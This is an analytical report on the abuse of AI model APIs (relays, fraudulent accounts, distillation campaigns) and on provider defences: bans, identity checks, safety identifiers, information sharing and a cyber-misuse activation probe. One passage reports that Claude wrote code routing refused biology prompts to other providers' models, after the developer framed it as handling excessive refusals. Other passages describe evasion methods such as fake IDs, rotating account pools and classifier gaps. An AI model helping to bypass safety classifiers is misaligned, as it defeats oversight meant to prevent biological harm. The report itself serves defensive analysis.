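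According to Qian, relays also register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's free $5 credit. At the same prices, that credit is worth only 25 to 75 cents to a relay, so even a check that costs little to pass could make collecting it unprofitable. Start-up credits are much larger. Okta puts Anthropic's at $25,000 to $100,000 and Google's at up to $350,000, and it found another relay that claimed to run on start-up credit. A $25,000 credit resold at 5% of its face value brings in $1,250, enough to pay for a convincing fake company.

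A check should therefore be stricter the more credit it protects. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In its February 2026 report on distillation, the company said it had strengthened verification for start-ups, educational accounts and security research programmes, the routes that operators most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

Ordinary free trials attract the same abuse. One of Okta's customers, an AI video company, received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 network addresses. Removing the trial would stop most of this, but honest people would then have to pay before they knew whether the service was useful.

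### What operators did after bans

The laboratories in Anthropic's February report used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges. Its September report gives more detail about what happens when the company closes such accounts.

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Closing many linked accounts together is meant to force an operator to rebuild, but Anthropic either had not found the second pool or had not yet closed it. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. It doesn't give the date of the ban, so outsiders can't tell how much of that traffic came afterwards.

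Zhipu worked on a smaller scale, rotating through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 27 a day, to collect Claude's reasoning. An operator who expects to lose accounts at that rate can plan to replace them routinely, as the organised bot operators in World of Warcraft do.

In both cases the operator probably returned quickly. Delayed enforcement works best when an operator takes days to come back, so a reserve of accounts also removes much of the benefit of delaying.

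#### The companies' replies

These accounts come from Anthropic. Chen and Zhang reported that when Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not answer their request for comment before publication. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond when three US agencies made their own accusations in September. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and said that China's progress in AI came from its own technological strength.

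Another part of the Chinese government seems to have taken some of Anthropic's report seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the country's internet regulator began investigating whether the two companies had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation doesn't establish that they did, and it concerns customers' privacy rather than fraudulent accounts. But the regulator probably wouldn't have opened it if it were sure that no Chinese company had sent requests to Claude.

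### What a new account adds to the cost

An operator can spread the price of an account over everything it does with that account before the ban:

added cost per exchange = price of an account ÷ exchanges before the ban

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 exchanges per account. If an account costs $5, it adds about three-quarters of a cent to each exchange. The $5 is an assumption, because no one has published a reliable market price for these accounts. The table also uses this price for other campaigns. The Alibaba figures are from Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, and cover only April to June.

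| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | 0.7 cents |
| Alibaba, April to June | 29 million | 25,000 | 1,160 | 0.4 cents |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,820 | 0.2 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 1.9 cents |
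| Moonshot's forwarded customer requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 9 cents |

These are rough averages. The Zhipu row assumes that all the exchanges Anthropic counted in its reasoning-extraction system went through the 273 accounts. Moonshot's accounts belonged to a relay network that may also have carried other traffic, in which case Moonshot's real cost per exchange would be lower.

A provider can raise operators' costs by banning accounts earlier, making accounts more expensive, or both. The next table shows what 16 million exchanges would require under these changes.

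| Price of an account | Exchanges before the ban | Accounts needed | Total cost of accounts | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 670 | 24,000 | $120,000 | 0.7 cents |
| $5 | 67 | 240,000 | $1.2 million | 7 cents |
| $30 | 670 | 24,000 | $720,000 | 4 cents |
| $30 | 67 | 240,000 | $7.2 million | 45 cents |

A laboratory that can afford to train a leading model can certainly afford $120,000, and probably $7.2 million if the answers are good enough. It may have more trouble finding 240,000 accounts. A relay can afford less. Suppose a typical exchange costs ten cents at the official price and the relay sells it for one cent. If accounts add 0.7 cents to the cost of each exchange, they take most of the relay's income, and if they add seven cents, it loses money on every request. More expensive accounts therefore hurt a relay's ordinary business well before they deter a large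 laboratory, though they may still affect the laboratory indirectly if it depends on relays for its accounts.

Bans have to come very early to raise a busy operator's costs much. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. Banning each account after a full day would still add only around 0.6 cents per exchange. To raise that to 14 cents, Anthropic would have to close each account within an hour. A rate limit on new accounts has a similar effect without any detection. If a new account could make only 67 exchanges a day, it would have to survive for ten days to be as useful as the average one in February.

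#### Counting time instead of money

Bans also take up an operator's time, and for some operators this matters more. If each account takes ten minutes to set up by hand, 24,000 accounts take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If bans came ten times as early, the operator would need ten times as many accounts, which would take 20 years. An attacker who needs 64 accounts for a single hacking task would need about 11 hours to set them up.

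But operators rarely do this work by hand. Merchants who sold Twitter accounts had software for it, and a buyer could order a thousand accounts and have them the next day. An operator who buys accounts in advance avoids even that wait. A check takes up an operator's time only if software can't pass it and the operator can't buy accounts that have already passed it.

### Which checks raise the price?

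#### Phone numbers and payment cards

Market prices show how much a check costs the people who evade it. In the Twitter study, accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with three cents without one. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for ten cents and phone-verified ones for 45 cents to $1.50. Some phone-verified Google accounts cost only three cents. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they could not confirm that the others worked.

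A phone check can thus multiply the price of a very cheap account, but the extra dollar or so matters much less for AI access. Adding $1.50 to a $5 account would raise the cost in the February campaigns from 0.7 cents per exchange to just under one cent. Anthropic already requires a phone number, and Qian reports that specialised suppliers provide foreign numbers that pass the check. The check takes about a minute for an honest user with a mobile phone from a supported country, but it may shut out honest users who don't have one.

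A provider could make payment checks stricter by comparing the card's billing address with other details and refusing cards it has linked to abuse. Operators get around this with virtual cards, as Alibaba did, or with stolen ones. A stolen card costs the operator little and leaves the loss with the cardholder, the bank or the provider. Stolen API keys are worse, because they belong to real customers who have already passed every check, and a ban cuts off the victim as well as the thief.

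Willison suggests a strict limit on what each API key can spend. This would make a stolen key less valuable and protect its owner from a huge bill. But a customer's product would stop working if its own users suddenly became active enough to reach the limit.

#### Government ID with a live selfie

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. This check is harder to automate than phone verification because the system compares a face with the document. If the provider keeps a record of who has passed, it can also stop a banned person from verifying a second account.

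Qian describes two ways around it. Some operators use AI to make fake documents and imitate a live face, and others recruit real people in poorer countries to pass the check for them. Her evidence for the recruitment comes partly from informal conversations, and she gives no figures for how often either method works against Anthropic. As a precedent, she cites Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises. It led to a black market in which scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. The $30 row in the cost table is therefore a plausible guess at the price of a verified account, though faces and documents for AI accounts could cost more or less.

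At that price, an identity check would not stop a well-funded laboratory. It would raise the cost of the 64 accounts for the hacking task from $320 to about $1,900, which might deter a casual criminal but not one who expects to steal much more. People who sell their faces also take a risk, because criminals can reuse their details to open bank accounts and the police may come looking for the sellers.

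Anthropic says that it can require verification when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. But an operator can abandon the account and buy another. The check then costs the operator at most the price of a new unverified account, no matter how much a verified one would cost.

A selective check is still useful because legitimate customers can pass it. In the earlier example, a detector flags 9,500 abusive accounts and 99,900 legitimate ones. If the provider asked them all to verify instead of banning them, and 95% of the legitimate customers did so, about 5,000 legitimate customers would lose access. That is still a lot of people, but the provider could ask for verification on much weaker evidence than a ban requires, and so reach abusive accounts sooner. An operator who abandons each account when asked to verify would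 lose it earlier than if the provider had waited for enough evidence to ban it.

Identity verification burdens some honest users more than others. Most would need a few minutes, but some have no valid document or work for companies that don't let them send one to a supplier. Others reasonably worry about a leak, since they can't change their face the way they can change a password. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people this, but a poor detector will repeatedly flag the same kinds of honest customers for verification, such as those who travel or use a company gateway.

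A strict check at one company also has limited value if the same model is available elsewhere. The relays that Okta found used accounts at Amazon and Google to reach Claude. An operator needs only the cheapest account that gives access to the model, so Anthropic can't raise the operator's costs much on its own if a cloud company gives out accounts more freely.

#### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a secret cryptographic key, usually stored on a phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Okta recommends that AI providers require one at sign-up. It argues that operators can't produce passkeys in bulk and says it has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks.

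This is weak evidence, because Okta sells passkey support and operators have no reason to use passkeys while most services accept something easier. Passkeys are very good at preventing the theft of existing accounts, because there is no password to steal, but they are less suited to limiting the number of new ones. One device can hold passkeys for many accounts, and some password managers create and store them entirely in software. A passkey also doesn't identify its owner, so a banned operator can make another. Requiring passkeys would burden honest users less than an identity check, although those with old or shared computers might have trouble.

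Okta also recommends replacing permanent API keys with tokens that expire after a short time. A thief who copies such a token can use it only briefly, which would reduce the supply of stolen access. Short-lived tokens would do little against a relay that registered its own accounts, because the relay's software could request a new token whenever the old one expired.

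## What can a provider not see behind an intermediary?

Checks on new accounts apply to whoever opens the account, but at an AI API someone else often writes the prompts. A request may come through a company's product, a cloud platform, a relay or a thief with a stolen key.

A website usually deals with the client's own software, even when a bot uses a residential proxy. Most such proxies pass the encrypted data along without decrypting it, so the encryption handshake still comes from the bot, and the site can still run a script in the bot's browser. The site can sometimes detect the proxy too, because the proxy answers the site's basic network messages itself, but the handshake has to travel on to the bot and back, which takes measurably longer.

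A relay for AI models ends the customer's connection at its own server, reads the request and opens a new connection to the AI provider. The provider therefore sees the relay's handshake, account and network address instead of the customer's. Only the prompt still comes from the customer, and the relay can change it.

| Who sends the request | What the provider sees | What it may not see | Whom a ban hits |
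|---|---|---|---|
| The user, directly | Account, payment, connection and prompts | The user's real identity | The user |
| A business's application | The business's account and its users' prompts | Which user wrote which prompt | Everyone who uses the application |
| A cloud platform that sells the model | Whatever the cloud company passes on | Account and payment details | The cloud company's customer, if the cloud company agrees to act |
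| A relay | The relay's accounts, with many customers' prompts mixed together | Who the customers are and how many there are | All customers on that account, until the relay moves them |
| A thief with a stolen key | The victim's account | The thief | The victim as well as the thief |

Banning all intermediaries would shut out many honest customers. Routers such as OpenRouter, which give developers one account for many companies' models, forward requests much as relays do. Qian distinguishes routers from relays by their open agreements with AI companies and their ordinary prices, but a provider cannot see either in a single request.

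When a key is stolen, the provider can compare new requests with the victim's past use. Requests for attack code should stand out if the key belongs to a bookkeeping product, but they would be much harder to notice if it belongs to a security company. The extortionists who used a stolen key for about three weeks broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity platform, while their requests appeared to come from the victim's business. Cancelling the key but leaving the account open spares the victim most of the disruption. The thief can still find another key, and one member of this group had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

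### Virologists behind a platform and a relay

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

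The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. It sent their traffic through servers in the United States, which hid their locations, and used a service with zero data retention to hide what they asked. Anthropic seems to have learned about the platform largely through the platform's developers, who used Claude for their own work through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service.

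Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. They had never depended on the developers' accounts, so the bans probably had little effect on them. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

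Anthropic also found an account that had been used to write a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The account had a randomly generated email address, and its logins came through proxies that a banned account farm (a business that registers accounts in bulk) had also used. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had produced the entire application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and dosing, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

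When several customers share an account, a monitor that tracks each account can miss misuse or mistake innocent requests for it. Suppose twelve customers send equal numbers of requests through one account, and 10% of one customer's requests look dangerous, while none of the others' do. Only about 0.8% of the account's requests then look dangerous, which may be too few to attract attention. But if each of the twelve innocently sends three ambiguous requests a week, the account's 36 requests look like one person's persistent attempts at misuse. Closing the account cuts off all twelve customers, and the provider can't tell which of them come back through the relay's next account.

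### Users who thought they were using another model

The customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude had not chosen it. A developer in Europe could send a request to a router, which would pass it to one of these companies, which would pass it to Anthropic through a fraudulent account. Each company in such a chain knows only the parties directly before and after it.

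Anthropic still learned a lot about some of these people from what they typed or uploaded. One, whom it thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked what they believed was Kimi to examine surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and judge whether that person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several other companies. Anthropic also received working passwords for a Russian government database through DeepSeek. A relay therefore hides the user's connection, but the provider can often still read the content. Zero data retention removes the content afterwards but doesn't hide the connection, and the chikungunya platform used it together with a relay.

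The person tracking someone in Chengdu had no account that Anthropic could close. Banning Moonshot's accounts would stop Moonshot from collecting Claude's answers, but it wouldn't stop the surveillance, because that person would presumably get answers from Kimi instead and might never notice the change.

Neither company has publicly explained the forwarding. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer a query sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. The day before Anthropic published its report, China's Ministry of Commerce called American claims about distillation groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry was responding to the US agencies' advisory, so it had not addressed the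 forwarding. The Chinese internet regulator's investigation of both companies is the closest thing to outside support for Anthropic's account.

### When the abuse moves elsewhere

A provider also cannot see what abusers do after they leave. After the bans, the developer of the virologists' platform changed it to send biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. An automated test sent prompts that Claude normally refuses and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic would then have seen fewer dangerous requests from the platform, just as it would have if the scientists had given up.

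Zhipu divided its work between companies when it abandoned Fable. It took solutions to hacking problems from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The dating-app fraudsters divided their work similarly. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, a small model from another provider suggested replies for the real people on the apps, and a third model produced the profile pictures. Each provider saw work that looked fairly ordinary, so Anthropic passed details to the others.

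Some abusers leave commercial providers altogether. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no provider can monitor it or close an account. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5, was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks, though not as good at finding and exploiting new weaknesses.

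How much one company's monitoring can prevent therefore depends on the abuser's next best option. Suppose a criminal group could break into 100 organisations a year with the best commercial model, 90 with a rival company's model, 70 with an open model and 30 without AI. If only the first company monitors, and does so perfectly, it prevents 10 break-ins, because the group switches to the rival. If every company monitors perfectly, they prevent 30. They cannot prevent the other 40 that AI makes possible unless the makers of open models limit what those models can do.

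Displacement is not always so easy. The bird-flu researcher described earlier continued for weeks with Anthropic's weakest models, which suggests that finding something better took some effort, although Anthropic couldn't have seen what the researcher did on other services. Switching also takes time, and the alternative may fall much further short on difficult biology than on routine hacking.

Even if monitoring prevents little misuse on a provider's own platform, it also gives the provider information to share. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Such a search covers only people who stayed on the platform. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk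 model* notes that sophisticated attackers may deliberately avoid Anthropic, so its data probably understate what the most capable ones do. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in its report involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models. Strong safeguards would explain that finding, but so would abusers going elsewhere or escaping detection.

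### Identifiers for end users

The simplest remedy for an honest intermediary is to send a safety identifier with each request, so that the provider knows which requests come from the same person. The intermediary creates the identifier by hashing the user's email address or internal number, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same code but is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, it can send a session code instead, according to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*.

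Businesses have a strong reason to send these optional codes. If a business sends none and cybersecurity monitoring detects too much suspicious activity, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the model instead of one user's.

Routers can pass identifiers along. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that it combines the user code a business supplies with its own hashed identity before sending it to a provider that requires one. If a business supplies no code, all of its users share one identity, and a block caused by one can affect them all. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says the gateway forwards the code to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the form each expects, even when customers reach the model through a cloud platform. If one company's model fails and the gateway tries another's, it sends the same code. Two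 providers that compared records could then recognise the same unnamed person.

Providers usually couldn't link one person's activity across applications. One business might hash an email address and another its own customer number, so a person who splits a task between two applications looks like two people. If every business hashed email addresses in the same way, providers could link the two accounts. But anyone with a list of email addresses could then hash each one and find out whose codes they were, which would defeat much of the purpose of hashing.

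A blocked user can also register with the business again using another email address. OpenAI asks businesses to prevent this, so recognising returning abusers falls to companies that may have little experience of it.

Identifiers also depend on the intermediary's honesty. A relay can invent a new identifier for every request, which makes one customer look like thousands of people who each ask a single question. A provider might find it suspicious that none of them return, since real applications have regular users. But a careful relay could imitate normal returning users, and the provider would then be worse off than with no identifiers because it would trust false ones. Identifiers therefore help a provider find an abuser among an honest company's customers, but give it little protection against a company built for evasion.

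### Monitoring without stored prompts

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still check a request because it needs the text only for a moment, but nobody can read that text a week later, when a second suspicious request makes the first one seem important. OpenAI compensates by blocking individual suspicious cybersecurity requests from customers with these contracts, sometimes partway through an answer. A provider that can't store evidence therefore loses much of its ability to delay enforcement, and each immediate block gives the operator a result to learn from.

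A provider can keep some record of suspicious activity without keeping the prompts. OpenAI may still restrict a user or organisation under such a contract once suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, which implies that it keeps at least a count. A provider could similarly record the time, type of concern and safety identifier for each flagged request. An investigator could then see that someone had asked 40 worrying questions about viruses, but not whether the questions came from a vaccine laboratory.

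Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data and having evidence about the customer's institution. The chikungunya case supports this, because the scientists kept their access through partners that stored no data. But retention exposes innocent people's private information to theft, legal demands and curious employees. A hospital or law firm may be legally barred from using a model that keeps its clients' data.

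Anthropic's compromise for Fable, which lets business customers hold the 30 days of data themselves, suits a bank that wants to protect its clients. It would work badly for the virologists' platform, because the operator would hold the evidence against itself. A provider could reserve the option for customers whose business it has checked, and require an intermediary to identify its own customers before offering them zero data retention.

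### Sharing what one company finds

An abuser who uses three providers may look harmless to each, or may move to the next after a ban. Suppose each provider needs seven days to detect the abuser. If the providers work separately, the abuser gets 21 days of access by using one after another. If the first provider shares what it found and the others recognise the abuser immediately, the abuser gets only seven days.

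Technical details called indicators, such as a server address, a domain name or a distinctive prompt, can identify an operator at other companies. An account number is useless outside the company that issued it. A prompt template could be more useful than a network address because the operator may keep using it after changing accounts and companies, although an operator who learns that it is on a list of indicators can reword it.

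The US government wants companies to share more information. In April 2026, the White House said it planned to give American AI companies intelligence on distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI asked model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare activity with one another, as ExecutiveGov reports. Cloud platforms and aggregators such as OpenRouter matter here because they may hold the account through which a customer reaches several companies' models. The advisory alleges that operators spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

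Email companies have shared blocklists since the 1990s. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, publishes lists of network addresses, and a mail server can check a sender against them before accepting a message. Bot-defence vendors get a similar benefit without a public list. Cloudflare, for example, can use what it learns from an attack on one shop to score requests to another.

No intermediary in the AI industry has such a wide view, and a blocklist would work less well there. A list of relays' addresses goes out of date as soon as the relays change servers, and it can include innocent households whose connections are used as residential proxies. The chikungunya operator returned with new identities within days even though Anthropic had shared its findings. Spam is also easier to prove than misuse, because recipients can report it and a spam address sends much the same message to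 thousands of people. The only evidence that a virologist is dangerous may be a private conversation that two experts interpret differently.

Mistakes would also spread. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If four other companies had copied its bans automatically, each affected customer might have had to appeal five times, mostly to companies with no evidence of their own. A shared indicator is safer as a reason to investigate than as a reason to ban. It should carry an expiry date and a note of how strong the evidence is.

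### Competition and privacy law

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals about whom they will serve, so exchanging technical facts is much safer than agreeing on a common response. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. An AI company can therefore tell others that a particular server sent stolen keys and let each decide how to respond.

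Distillation is harder because the suspected abuser is a competitor. If the leading American companies jointly drew up a list of rival laboratories to exclude, it could look like an attempt to protect their market, even if every laboratory on it had used fraudulent accounts. According to Chen and Li, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce has already made a similar accusation against the US government, calling the September advisory further evidence of American attempts to suppress competition. Companies would be in a stronger position if they shared evidence of specific conduct, such as stolen cards and false identities, and named the suspected culprit only to recipients who need the name.

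The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from competition claims when they exchange indicators of cyber threats, but requires them to remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. Congress wrote the law to expire in 2025, so its protection has since depended on extensions. The law concerns threats to computer systems, so it fits information about a hacker's server or a stolen API key but does not fit a virologist's prompts well.

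Privacy law limits what a company can put in an indicator. Under EU data-protection rules, a person's network address or hashed email address can still be personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing it and should share no more than necessary. Preventing fraud can be a legal basis. Sending a customer's whole conversation to a competitor would be far harder to justify, particularly if it contains confidential research or, as with the forwarded Kimi requests, other people's data.

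Anthropic shared different information about its biology cases with different recipients. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries from the public, because it doesn't claim that they intended harm and being identified could endanger them. It gave its findings on the chikungunya platform to the affected AI companies and to governments. A general blocklist would have to leave out most of the context that made those findings worth investigating, and a scientist on it might lose access to every major model without learning why.

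## How is misuse told apart from legitimate automated use?

A bot detector often only has to establish whether a person is present, but an AI provider has to work out what a customer intends to do with an answer. Websites increasingly have to judge purpose too. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a shopper who browses a store and then hands the checkout to an AI assistant. The shop couldn't tell whether the customer is honest just from knowing which part of the visit was automated.

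### Why a bad purpose is hard to confirm

Researchers need correctly labeled examples to build or test a detector. For bot detection, they can get these examples by buying fake visitors, as Venugopalan and colleagues did. For misuse detection, no seller can supply requests that are guaranteed to have a bad purpose. A provider can pay testers to attack its model, but testers only imitate criminals, and may do so badly.

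In real traffic, the provider has to infer the purpose from text that the customer wrote. A company's security contractor and an attacker might both ask for help scanning the same network. The attacker can also claim to be the contractor, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. Some people are wrong about the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

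Most misuse labels are somebody's judgement about whether a conversation breaks a written policy. Pramod and colleagues point out that no policy can list every harmful aim in advance. A monitor's benchmark score probably overstates its performance in use, because real attackers can think of aims the benchmark doesn't contain.

### Venoms and toxins

Two biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how little the text may reveal. In one, a researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom peptides (small protein-like molecules) from several groups of venomous animals, then built software to generate improved versions. The stated aim was painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas also covered paralytic molecules related to toxins whose export governments control because they could incapacitate people.

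In the other case, a researcher redesigned a range of toxins on a computer, again mostly for stated medical purposes. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions vague. The vague wording could have been meant to hide a weapons project, but scientists also keep unpublished work from rivals. Both researchers belonged to state-supported programmes.

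Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through by design. The company built it to stop novices from making known biological weapons, but these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, which give wider access to customers the provider has vetted.

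The cases don't show how well a classifier could separate medical from military toxin research, because Anthropic never configured this one to do so. But both researchers framed their work as largely therapeutic, so a classifier that analyzed the text more closely would probably have found more therapeutic framing.

Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region. It could determine the researchers' location much more easily than their intent. The regional restriction would not have applied if they had worked in a supported country.

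### A classifier for hacking

A hacking session often contains more evidence of purpose, because the AI agent acts on particular computers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a detector for such sessions, built at the AI developer Reflection AI. Like activation watermarking, it reads the activations that the model computes anyway, but it has no secret key. It repeats four steps for every token:

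1. It compresses the activations from selected layers of the model into a much smaller set of numbers.
2. A small network combines these numbers with its memory of earlier tokens, which gives a new list of numbers, *u*ₜ.
3. It calculates a harm score, *p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *u*ₜ + *b*). The values of *w* and *b* come from training, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1.
4. If the score crosses a threshold, it raises a flag, perhaps partway through an answer.

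This kind of detector, called a probe, has about 350,000 parameters, while the model it monitors has about 501 billion. When the probe ran on an extra graphics processor and 64 people used the model at once, output slowed by 0.6%. Checking every token of every session could therefore be practical for a provider.

A language model labelled the data by splitting each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and working through a fixed set of policy questions for each. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both possibilities, and it labelled the chunk only if they led to the same verdict. Alfano and colleagues left the remaining chunks out of both the training labels and the test results, so the results describe the clearer cases. The excluded chunks may well include a network scan that could be an authorised test or the start of a break-in.

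#### What the flag rate means

Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a set kept aside for tuning. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. The same threshold gave different results on other kinds of traffic.

| Test | Harmful use caught | Legitimate use flagged |
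|---|---|---|
| New agent sessions | 93.1% of chunks | 5.44% of sessions |
| 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | None in the test | 0.56% of sessions |
| Single questions about security | 78.7% of requests | 5.73% of requests |

With a million legitimate sessions a day, a false-positive rate of 5.44% would produce 54,400 false flags, and a rate of 0.56% would produce 5,600. If there were also 1,000 harmful sessions and the probe caught them all, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct at the higher rate and about 15% at the lower rate.

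The false flags would also fall more heavily on certain customers. Someone who ran 20 ordinary coding sessions a week would get a false flag about every nine weeks, while a security tester whose work resembled the harder test sessions would get about one a week. A provider that closed accounts after several flags would therefore close many honest security testers' accounts.

A looser setting, which allows flags on at most 1% of harmless tuning sessions, reduced the flag rate for ordinary coding to 0.09% but caught only 67.6% of the harmful single requests. A language model could also check the probe's flags. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the coding sessions, but the comparison is rough because the model classified each session as a whole.

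On recorded attacks by an automated jailbreaking program, the probe also cut the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the program got no feedback on which attempts were flagged, whereas someone running a real attack might.

### How often do providers reverse a ban?

These tests don't show how many customers a provider wrongly bans, because the provider can run other checks before closing an account. Figures on appeals give some idea. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the others from its later updates.

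| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes, judged appeals more generously or corrected one large error, and the totals can't show which. The definition of a ban may have changed too. In early 2025, Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but by the end of that year it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

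OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests for data, but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers 2024 in the EU, has a heading for the "possible rate of error" but gives no rate for bans. It says staff usually review violations that may lead to a ban, and that a person reviews appeals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counted some warnings as suspensions of service in its 2025 data. These suspension figures therefore overstate how many people lost access.

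In one large, publicly known mistake, OpenAI suspended many accounts on 5 July 2026. It later reported that it had resolved the problem. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI support acknowledged that some users' appeals might have gone through before the fix. But the user who received that reply had lost their account a day before the mass suspension, and a specialised team had reviewed the ban by hand. Other readers of the thread could not tell whether the ban was correct.

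#### Comparison with websites and bot defence

Social media companies reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 30% of 165 million appealed decisions were reversed. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate, because the Commission's figure includes decisions about individual posts. Fraudsters also appeal, as they did in the Twitter study, which lowers the share of appeals that succeed.

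Bot-defence vendors tend to advertise their accuracy rather than publish how often they reverse a block. A blocked visitor usually has no account with the vendor and may be able to complain only to the website. But outsiders can test a vendor's claim by sending traffic they know to be automated, as Venugopalan and colleagues did. Researchers could run a partial version of this test on AI providers by doing legitimate security work through their own accounts and counting the bans. This would measure false positives, but not how much misuse the provider missed.

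### What must a banned user be told?

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists three broad grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. A banned user can still log in to fill out an appeal form. Giving only general reasons helps keep Anthropic's detection signals secret, but a researcher accused of repeated violations doesn't know which requests to explain in the appeal.

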